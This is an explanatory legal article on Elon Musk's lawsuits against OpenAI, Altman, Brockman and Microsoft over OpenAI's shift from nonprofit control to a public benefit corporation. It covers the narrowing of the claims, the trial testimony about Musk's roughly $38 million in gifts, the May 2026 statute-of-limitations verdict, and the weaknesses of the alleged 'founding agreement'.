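# Elon Musk's legal claims against OpenAI's for-profit shift: founding agreement, charitable trust and unjust enrichment

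## OpenAI's changing structure and the course of Musk's lawsuits

In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Oakland, California, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and two of its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He argued that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for anyone to inspect and use. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims that had gone to trial, so neither decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

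The case centers on the dealings of four of OpenAI's eleven co-founders: Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk and Altman were the nonprofit's first co-chairs. Altman is now OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman is its president. Sutskever, formerly its chief scientist, took part in the early arguments about OpenAI's structure and testified at the trial, but he is not a defendant. Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies defended the case together, and the court calls them the OpenAI defendants. Microsoft, which put $13 billion into OpenAI's for-profit arm between 2019 and 2023, was a separate defendant with its own lawyers. Musk has competed with OpenAI since he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, a point OpenAI's lawyers stressed.

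### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The founders set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal case, later summarised the undisputed facts in a ruling published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She wrote that the founders wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence, and agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open source it, and that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain.

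By 2017 OpenAI's founders had come to doubt that donations could pay for the work. They discussed several for-profit structures but could not agree on one, and Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, with a "capped-profit" model in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a set limit and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary that July and a further $2 billion in March 2021. Its largest investment, $10 billion in January 2023, went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which had replaced OpenAI LP as the entity that took outside investment.

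Up to this point the nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control. It dropped the plan on 5 May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in charge and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must weigh a public purpose named in its charter as well as shareholders' interests. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the same day that the lawsuit would continue.

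OpenAI completed the revised plan in October 2025, forming a new company called OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft received 27 per cent. How much control the foundation has in practice is debatable. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, a report on the end of the trial, described the two boards as identical except for one person and considered it only a theoretical possibility that the nonprofit's board would overrule the company's.

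When Musk first went to court, he could ask a judge to stop OpenAI from ending nonprofit control. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had dropped that plan and completed a different restructuring, which he was asking the court to undo.

### Two suits and two phases

Musk first sued in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 29 February 2024. He accused OpenAI and its executives of breaking a "founding agreement" that he said the founders had made in 2015. He withdrew that suit on 11 June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The 83-page federal complaint names Altman, Brockman and several OpenAI companies as defendants (Docket Alarm, 2024).

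Musk expanded the suit on 14 November 2024 with an amended complaint of 107 pages and 26 claims, which added Microsoft and the investor Reid Hoffman as defendants. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who had worked for Musk, joined him as plaintiffs. Some of the claims concerned promises and gifts, and these eventually reached a jury. In others, Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law, and they also invoked the federal racketeering statute.

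That month Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the case was over. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails suggestive but not sufficient, and called it "a toss-up" whether there was a charitable trust, a legal duty to use given property for a stated charitable purpose. But she thought an unlawful conversion could harm the public enough to justify an early trial.

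The case was split into phases so that part of it could go to trial early. Antitrust claims need long factual inquiry, and trying everything together might have delayed the whole case until 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported that, at a hearing on 4 April 2025, the judge set the trial for 16 March 2026. The trial was later postponed by six weeks. *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025) reported that she suspended the antitrust claims indefinitely. Phase one covered the claims about OpenAI's promises and Musk's gifts. Both sides had proposed lists of what it should include, and the judge adopted OpenAI's. Phase two covers the federal and California antitrust claims, along with claims of unfair competition and false advertising. It also covers the counterclaims OpenAI filed in April 2025, which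 allege that Musk was using bad-faith tactics to slow the company down.

A year later, shortly before the trial, the judge further divided phase one into a liability stage, on whether anyone had done wrong, and a remedies stage, on what to do about it. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* notes that she had earlier indicated she would not. Journalists have used "second phase" for both the antitrust claims and the remedies hearing, which are unrelated.

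### How 26 claims became three

Much of the narrowing of Musk's claims happened well before trial. The defendants first moved to dismiss, which required the judge to take the complaint's allegations as true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract, meaning one stated in words, because she did not accept that a collection of emails amounted to one. She let Musk proceed with the alternative theory of an implied-in-fact contract, a real agreement that the parties show by their conduct.

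In the same order of 1 May 2025, the judge also dismissed several other claims. She gave Musk leave to rewrite the racketeering claims, but they were not among those still pending in January 2026. She also dismissed the claims that Musk and Zilis had brought in OpenAI's own name against its leaders. She rejected the claim that Microsoft had assisted a fraud because the alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that could have helped the move to a for-profit before July 2019. She kept the separate claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty owed by someone in a position of trust.

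On 9 October 2025, after the judge ordered him to choose between overlapping theories, Musk dropped his claim for breach of an implied contract and kept his claim for unjust enrichment. Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone unfairly kept a benefit at another's expense, and a court can order repayment without finding that any contract existed. The choice also ended his claim that Microsoft had interfered with his contract with OpenAI. His lawyers conceded at a hearing on 7 January 2026 that this claim could not proceed without the contract claim.

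The January hearing was about summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial. To obtain it, a party must show that no important fact is genuinely in dispute and that the law, applied to the undisputed facts, entitles that party to win. The judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Refusing summary judgment therefore means only that there is something to try, and Musk's success at this stage did not indicate what the verdict would be.

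The OpenAI defendants sought summary judgment on the four phase one claims then remaining against them: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (a misleading breach of a duty of trust, which does not require proof of intent to deceive). Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on all four in her order of 15 January 2026 (available on FindLaw). She found real disputes about whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts, whether he had relied on Altman's and Brockman's assurances, and when he had learned, or should have learned, what OpenAI was doing, the question that decided the case in May.

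Microsoft did better, defeating both the interference and unjust enrichment claims. The unjust enrichment claim failed because Musk could not identify any benefit that Microsoft had received directly from him. The aiding and abetting claim survived because the judge thought the documents in evidence were enough to let jurors consider whether Microsoft had known of a breach. The documents included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of the commercial plans.

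Musk last narrowed his case on Friday 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, when the judge agreed to let him drop his fraud claims to "streamline" it. The law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World confirms that these included constructive fraud. Dropping them also left Musk with less to prove, because a fraud claim would have required him to show that Altman or Brockman knowingly deceived him, and neither of the remaining claims against them did.

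Reports differ on how many claims remained. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, wrote that two of the 26 were left, which is correct for the OpenAI defendants but omits the claim against Microsoft. Their count also overstates how many claims were gone, because the phase two claims were still pending. Three claims went to the jury, though some journalists were still listing four in May, a count that was out of date by then.

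### Trial and verdict

Jury selection took place on 27 April 2026, and Musk began testifying the next day. Over 11 days the jurors heard more than 20 witnesses, including all four founders named above and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

The nine jurors were an advisory jury, which federal procedure allows a judge to seat when the parties have no right to a binding jury verdict. Advisory jurors hear the evidence and answer the questions on a verdict form, but their answers guide the judge and do not bind her. This jury advised only on liability, and Gonzalez Rogers was to decide any remedies herself. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported on the eve of deliberations that she had indicated she would probably follow the jury. The verdict therefore carried more practical weight than the word "advisory" suggests.

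Jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers began hearing argument about remedies while they deliberated. That hearing stopped at 10:23, when a court official interrupted her with a note, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors had unanimously found that Musk missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

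The main phase one claims ended as follows.

| Claim | Against | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | Altman and OpenAI | The judge dismissed it on 1 May 2025 |
| Breach of implied-in-fact contract | Altman and OpenAI | Musk gave it up on 9 October 2025 in favour of unjust enrichment |
| Fraud | OpenAI defendants | Survived summary judgment; Musk dropped it on 24 April 2026 |
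| Constructive fraud | OpenAI defendants | Survived summary judgment; Musk dropped it on 24 April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI defendants | Went to trial; too late, 18 May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI defendants | Went to trial; too late, 18 May 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Microsoft won summary judgment on 15 January 2026 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | Went to trial; fell with the charitable trust claim, 18 May 2026 |

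Phase two had not yet been tried. After the verdict, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the court's permission to appeal immediately, without waiting for the other claims and counterclaims to be resolved. Eight days later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second trial phase on antitrust.

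## What Musk gave and what he told the jury

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Gonzalez Rogers listed that total among the undisputed facts in her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw. At trial, the lawyers argued about how much he had promised, why he stopped giving, and what he had wanted in return.

### The money

Musk gave OpenAI cash gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and paid $12.7 million in rent for its offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Excluding rent, he gave about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts. The last of these came in May 2017, according to deposition testimony (sworn answers given before trial) summarised in Lopatto and Robertson's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026).

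Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent after he left the board in February 2018. Those later payments came to just under $10 million, about a quarter of everything he gave. He was still paying the rent when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019 and took Microsoft's first $1 billion.

Musk had planned to give more than he did. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits, includes emails from early 2016 in which Altman warned that OpenAI would need more than he had budgeted. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. Musk kept to this for only about a year. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who manages his money, told him that he had "held off" on the next $5 million and asked whether to continue. Musk said yes, and the quarterly gifts never resumed.

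Birchall testified that Musk had directed about 60 donations in all (Field, Robertson and Lawler, 2026). The money reached OpenAI indirectly, at first through its fiscal sponsor YC.org, a tax-exempt charity that took gifts for OpenAI before it had its own exemption. Later donations went through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsoring charity owns the money and the donor only advises where it should go. OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue because the money took this route.

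In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave a little under 30 per cent of that, but his share was larger in the early years. OpenAI's tax returns, which were among the exhibits, list revenue of about $13 million for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, mostly from gifts and grants. Musk gave roughly $28 million before he left the board, so he probably supplied more than half of OpenAI's income in those two years. This comparison is rough because OpenAI may have recorded gifts made through YC.org in a different year. Musk told the jury that he "provided all of the initial funding", according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He was the main donor at the start, but the figures do not support his claim to have provided all the funding.

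When OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015, it said that its donors had together "committed $1 billion". By the end of 2020 they had given about 13 per cent of that. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes the whole sum as Musk's own commitment. Musk came close to accepting that description at trial, where he said, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes."

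Other totals for Musk's giving still circulate. His second amended complaint, filed in May 2025, gives about $44.8 million, according to Powered by AI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*. The Next Web's *Musk told the jury the OpenAI case is simple* used "roughly $44 million" during the trial. Birchall's figures from August 2017 are also too high. He counted $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, which with the later rent would total about $41 million. The 2017 figure probably includes the August gift that never went out.

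The $100 million figure comes from a post Musk wrote on X in March 2023. In his deposition, he said under oath that he "was mistaken". At trial, he said he believed that his money and intangible contributions together exceeded $100 million, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). That total was his own valuation, and most of it was not cash.

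### Cars, contacts and reputation

Four Tesla cars were Musk's only non-cash gift with a clear price. He offered them in July 2017 to thank some of OpenAI's early staff, and in January 2018 OpenAI sent him a letter acknowledging four sedans worth about $250,000 in total. OpenAI said in its motion that Musk had named the four employees who should receive them, and that it gave them the cars as bonuses.

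Before the trial, both sides had agreed that the cars were a gift to OpenAI. Musk contradicted this on 30 April, when he told the judge that he had bought the cars at full price and given them to the employees personally. Birchall testified next, and the lawyers showed him the letter, which treats the cars as a donation to OpenAI. Field and colleagues noticed the conflict but were unsure whether it mattered. The sum is trivial beside $38 million, but the answer did not help Musk, because a car given directly to an employee never becomes OpenAI's property and so could not form part of a charitable trust that OpenAI was bound to respect.

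Musk put much more weight on what he had personally done for OpenAI. He told the jury he had thought of the idea and the name, recruited the key people and "taught them everything I know". He said he had brought Sutskever from Google, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page never spoke to Musk again. He also said nobody else at OpenAI could get Microsoft's Satya Nadella to pick up the phone.

The exhibits support some of this. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. Other parts look weaker. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The email makes Musk's claim to sole credit hard to accept, though it does not show who first had the idea. When Musk offered in August 2016 to call Nadella, Altman had already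 negotiated a $50 million donation of computing power, apparently with Microsoft.

A trust needs property, and OpenAI had argued in its motion that time, expertise and reputation are not property that anyone can hold in trust. Even if the jurors believed all of this evidence, Musk's personal contributions could not add to the trust he was asking the court to enforce, though they could make it seem more unfair that others had grown rich from OpenAI.

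### What Musk told the jury

Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours over three days, from 28 to 30 April 2026. He presented the case as a matter of principle, saying on the first day, "It's not OK to steal a charity," as Axios reported in *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). He warned that a win for Altman and Brockman would set a precedent for "looting every charity in America". This overstated the legal effect, because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

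In OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the founders set it up as a nonprofit "organized exclusively for charitable purposes". Reuters pointed out that the launch announcement from the same month does not contain the word "charity", but the articles make that omission less significant. The jurors, who had both documents in evidence, had to decide whether Musk's gifts carried a more specific duty than this general charitable purpose.

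On the second day, Musk's own lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about his loss of faith in OpenAI. Musk said that he had at first supported it enthusiastically, then became uncertain, and finally came to believe that "they were looting the nonprofit". He called himself "a fool" for paying for someone else's startup. Later that day he said he had given OpenAI "$38 million of essentially free funding", which its leaders had used to create an $800 billion company. He had described his funding in nearly the same words in an email to his co-founders in September 2017.

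The difference between the two sums proves little about who broke a promise, and it doesn't show how much of the $800 billion came from Musk's gifts. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion, more than 300 times as much as he gave, and thousands of other decisions shaped the company between his donations in 2016 and 2026. If the case had reached the question of money, someone would have had to separate the effect of his gifts from everything else.

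Musk told the jury he had no objection to a for-profit arm as long as it served the nonprofit and capped what investors could earn. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reports that he and the other founders had talked of a "subsidiary" of the nonprofit, which he thought consistent with its mission. He complained that "the for-profit has become the main thing". In his opening statement, Molo had compared the for-profit arm to a gift shop, which a museum may run but which "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos".

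This position was more careful than the slogan about stealing a charity, and it fitted better with emails in which Musk himself had discussed for-profit structures. But the subsidiary that OpenAI announced in 2019 capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit, so on Musk's own account its existence was not enough to show a breach. He had to persuade the jury that OpenAI went too far later, as the business grew, and it is hard to say at what point that growth would become a breach.

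As evidence that he was not after money for himself, Musk testified that Altman offered him equity in late 2022, after he complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. Musk told the jury that "it felt like a bribe". Altman's text message from the time supports part of this account, because it mentions that Musk had turned down equity earlier, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company. The message is not evidence of what Musk would have accepted in 2017, when the proposed terms were very different.

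### The cross-examination

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, first asked Musk how much his businesses compete with OpenAI, and then whether it was true that he had not contributed a billion dollars. Musk talked about losing trust in the team. When Savitt repeated the question, Musk said he had contributed his reputation and ideas, and added, "Without me, it would not exist." The judge told him to answer, and he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

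The exchange was awkward for Musk, but it was not a defence to his claims. If his gifts came with a binding purpose, that purpose covered the money he gave, whether or not he gave more. The shortfall still helped OpenAI, because it fitted the company's explanation of why it had to look for investors and made Musk look as if he had exaggerated his own role.

Musk said he stopped paying because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. Courthouse News' *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman 'stole a charity' in OpenAI feud* quotes him as saying he had started to "get uncomfortable" with its direction. Savitt had told the jury that Musk used his funding promises to bully the other founders. An email from Birchall, shown to the jury the next day, partly supported this. Birchall wrote that a payment was ready to go out when he heard that Musk had put the funding on hold until Brockman and Sutskever "came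 to terms on the right path moving forward". The founders were then negotiating over a for-profit company. So Musk was using the money as leverage, though he may also have been losing trust in the other founders.

He gave a different reason for ending the rent payments in 2020. He said he no longer trusted Altman by then, because OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, one of its language models. Savitt asked whether that was when the others had broken the deal. Musk said it was not, but that he had been "uncomfortable".

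Savitt's strongest material was about control. In September 2017 the founders were working out who would own and run a new for-profit company. One draft gave Musk 51.2 per cent of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each. Sutskever suggested giving Musk three board seats and the other three founders one each. Musk wanted the right to appoint four, which would have turned a tie into a majority if there were no other seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly as the board grew to about 12 members.

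Musk did not deny any of this on the stand. He said he had felt entitled to initial control and the largest shareholding because he had provided much of the early money. According to Lopatto and Robertson, he called such control "standard practice" and said that new investors would soon have diluted it. In Musk's favour, Birchall described the draft with the 51.2 per cent as one that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing, so the majority stake was not simply Musk's demand. But the two men objected soon afterwards that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence.

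In his opening statement, Savitt had summed up the episode: "He supported a for-profit, so long as he was in control." The emails show that Musk was willing to consider a for-profit company, which makes it harder to believe that he cared only about the nonprofit form, but they do not show that he agreed to the companies OpenAI later built without him. Musk had made his last quarterly gift in May 2017, four months before these negotiations, so what he wanted in September is weak evidence of the terms on which he gave the money.

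Savitt also had two older emails, written closer to the time of the gifts. In November 2015, a month before the founders set OpenAI up, Musk told Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. In December 2016, while he was making his quarterly gifts, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Musk told the jury that he was only speculating. That is a fair reading of the second email, which is about falling behind Google and makes no proposal. Still, both emails suggest that he saw the nonprofit structure as a choice that had drawbacks and could be reconsidered.

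Savitt also questioned Musk's motives for suing. Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and that his own company, xAI, has the same problem. Savitt listed Musk's businesses, and Musk agreed that all of them were for-profit. Asked why he had not started another nonprofit since leaving OpenAI, he answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," as Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). This testimony did not defeat his claims, because he did not have to prove that his motives were pure, but it gave the jurors reasons to doubt him on matters where they had mainly his word.

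Savitt asked Musk on the last day whether a lawyer had set terms for his donations, and Musk said no. He acknowledged that he had no contract with OpenAI about them and said he had relied on its founding mission and corporate charter when he gave the money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

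## The alleged founding agreement

The first claim in Musk's first lawsuit, filed two years before the trial, was breach of a contract he called the "Founding Agreement". He gave up the last version of that claim in October 2025, so the jury never had to decide whether he and OpenAI had a contract. At trial he acknowledged that he had no contract with OpenAI about his donations.

### What a contract needs

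A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. One side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each gives or promises something in return. Lawyers call this exchange consideration, and it separates a contract from a gift. Someone who gives money to a museum because he likes its plans has made a gift, even if the director described the plans in detail. If the director promises to build a new wing in return for the money, there may be a contract.

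The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy to order. The claimant must then show that he kept his side of the bargain, that the other side did not, and that the breach harmed him.

An express contract can be spoken or written. An implied-in-fact contract, which the parties show by their conduct, is just as binding. For example, a customer who lets a barber cut his hair owes the usual price even if neither mentioned money. Both kinds of contract require a real agreement with terms that a court can apply. Calling the founding agreement implied could help Musk address the lack of a signed document, but it could not make vague terms clear enough to enforce.

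### The February 2024 complaint

In his state-court *Complaint* (2024), Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that the new lab would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity, not for a company seeking to maximise shareholder profits. Under the alleged agreement, the lab would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. He said that in exchange he had given tens of millions of dollars, advised on research and recruited leading scientists.

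Musk had no single document that contained all these terms. He said the founders had recorded them in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and in emails over several years. In the first email, on 25 May 2015, Altman suggested an AI project whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation." On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, under which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk answered, "Agree on all."

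Musk alleged that OpenAI breached the founding agreement in 2023 by licensing its new language model, GPT-4, exclusively to Microsoft, keeping the model's design secret while charging people to use it, and letting Microsoft onto the nonprofit's board. Microsoft had only a non-voting observer seat.

Musk was much less critical of OpenAI's earlier conduct. He alleged that it had set up the for-profit arm to fund the nonprofit's mission, as the founding agreement intended. He also played down the exclusive licence that OpenAI gave Microsoft for GPT-3 in 2020, because OpenAI had published a detailed paper from which others could build similar models. At trial, however, he gave that licence as the reason he stopped paying OpenAI's rent. Dating the breach to 2023 helped him argue that he had sued in time, but it also meant that, by his own account, the founding agreement allowed a good deal of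 commercial activity.

The complaint contained four other claims, all resting on the same promises. One was promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to his detriment, even if he gave nothing in exchange. This was a sensible fallback in case a judge decided that Musk's money had been a gift. Another was breach of fiduciary duty, for which he cited a California statute on using charitable donations for the purposes donors intended. He later developed that idea into his charitable trust claim. He also accused OpenAI of unfair competition, for soliciting donations under false pretences, and asked for an accounting, a full statement of how it had used the money.

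### GPT-4 and Microsoft's licence

Musk also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 "constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". This mattered because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft covered only technology developed before AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached that point. If GPT-4 was already AGI, Microsoft had no right to it under the licence, and OpenAI had given a private company technology that, according to Musk, the founders had promised to develop for everyone.

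His evidence was mostly GPT-4's test scores. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

The words in brackets weaken the quotation, since an incomplete version of AGI may not be AGI. Musk's definition of AGI, a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks, was also easier to meet than OpenAI's. OpenAI's web page explaining the limit on Microsoft's licence defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 did well in exams, but it was not highly autonomous and could not do most people's jobs better than they could.

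Musk had a stronger argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors then left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the new directors, who would have strong reasons never to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration. But the licence left the decision to the board, and Musk was not a party to the licence, so he would have had to explain why a court should overrule the board at his request.

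Musk wanted the same ruling on Q*, a secret OpenAI project known from news reports, though he conceded that it was unclear what Q* was. No court ruled on either request.

### What the documents promised

The certificate of incorporation was the most formal document Musk had. Jonathan Levy, an incorporator, signed it on 8 December 2015 and filed it with the state of Delaware. Under its sentence on open source, OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

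This wording leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. "Seek to" only requires OpenAI to try, so it could fail to open source a model without breaking its word. OpenAI can also cite "for the public benefit" as a reason to hold back technology that might do harm. "When applicable" is even vaguer, because the certificate contains no test for when open sourcing applies and nobody has the job of deciding.

The sentence still has some force, because courts do enforce promises to make an effort. OpenAI would have found it hard to defend a policy of never considering open source, and keeping a model closed purely to make more money would also fit badly with "for the public benefit". But Musk needed a rule under which keeping GPT-4 closed was clearly a breach. OpenAI could answer that secrecy reduced the risk of misuse, or that the income paid for research that would benefit the public, and a judge would have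 found little in the certificate to test either answer against. Musk alleged a much stricter term, under which only safety could justify keeping technology closed, but the certificate has no such limit.

The certificate's language about money is firmer. OpenAI's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets may benefit a private person. A judge could apply those terms, but American charities routinely adopt such language to qualify for tax exemption, and it protects the public, not a particular donor. The certificate also leaves room for a for-profit subsidiary, since it allows OpenAI to do anything a nonprofit lawfully can to further its purposes.

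Delaware courts treat a company's certificate as a contract between the company and its shareholders, which might have given Musk another basis for a claim. But OpenAI's certificate rules this out because it says the company has no shares and no members. Musk nevertheless alleged in the federal case that he had been a member until February 2018, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

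OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020. In 2015 its specific purpose had been to fund the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an appeal to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The rule against private gain remained. The old purpose was an activity, and the new one is a result that OpenAI could pursue in different ways, so people could accept the new wording whether they thought open source was the safest course or a reckless one.

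If Musk had a contract dating from 2015, OpenAI could not have changed it just by amending its certificate. But the amendment shows why it is odd to treat the certificate as a contract with Musk. He had left the board two years earlier and had no vote on the change. He kept paying OpenAI's rent for almost five months afterward, though he may not have known about the new wording.

The emails of June 2015 look more like an offer and an acceptance, but Altman was describing what a future lab "would" do, and the passages that Musk quoted contain nothing about open source or how much he would pay. OpenAI did not exist yet, and by Musk's own account Altman approached Brockman only after this exchange, so Musk's reply, "Agree on all", could not by itself bind OpenAI or Brockman. A company can adopt a deal that its founders made before it existed, but Musk would have had to show that OpenAI did so.

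Musk also relied on OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement, in which the founders described their goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The announcement is weak evidence of a promise to him. When Gonzalez Rogers later considered his false advertising claim, she noted that exhibits to his own federal complaint showed he had helped to write it.

Perhaps the closest thing to a bargain came on 20 September 2017, during the dispute over a for-profit company. Musk told his co-founders to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This resembles an exchange, since Musk was offering money in return for a commitment. But Altman expressed only enthusiasm, and neither man wrote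 how long OpenAI would have to remain a nonprofit. Musk's email also raises doubt about the alleged 2015 agreement, because he had less reason to ask for a firm commitment if the founders had already made a binding promise, although he may have wanted them to repeat it.

OpenAI did not disclose any agreement with Musk when it applied for tax exemption in 2016, according to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw. In its later contracts with Microsoft, it stated that the deals would not break any obligation to a third party. These documents are evidence against a formal contract. They are weaker evidence against an informal understanding, which people seldom report on a tax form. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in telling Microsoft that nobody else had a claim.

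### OpenAI's denial and the end of the state suit

OpenAI's lawyers answered within a week. In *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed on 6 March to request a judge who specialised in complicated cases, they wrote that there was "no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk". They called the agreement a fiction that Musk had invented to claim a share in the success of a company he had abandoned, and argued that the certificate and the emails contained no promises to him.

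They also argued that Musk had given inconsistent accounts of which documents recorded the agreement. This was fair, because he had listed some and added "among other places". But they went too far in saying he had never alleged that his donations depended on OpenAI following a specific business plan. In his promissory estoppel claim, Musk alleged that he gave the money "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit" devoted to safe, open-source AGI. That is certainly a condition, though OpenAI could reply that it describes a mission and not a business plan.

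On 27 March OpenAI filed a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called the founding agreement "make-believe". According to Law360's *'Make Believe' Can't Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024), OpenAI also argued that the complaint was so vague that everyone had to guess what Musk was alleging.

The state court never ruled on these arguments, because Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a judge was due to hear them. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that his lawyers gave no reason and that he withdrew without prejudice, so he could sue again. The timing suggests that he expected a ruling against him, though he may also have preferred to start again in federal court, where he soon added racketeering claims.

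### The contract claims in federal court

The founding agreement had a smaller part in the federal suit that Musk filed in August. OpenAI's lawyers mocked the change in their October motion to dismiss, writing that the "carcass" of the agreement was now "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint" (Fortune, 2024). Musk now brought his contract claims only against Altman and OpenAI, not Brockman.

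At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust". She replied that it was "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). A handshake agreement can be binding, but the claimant still has to prove what the two sides agreed.

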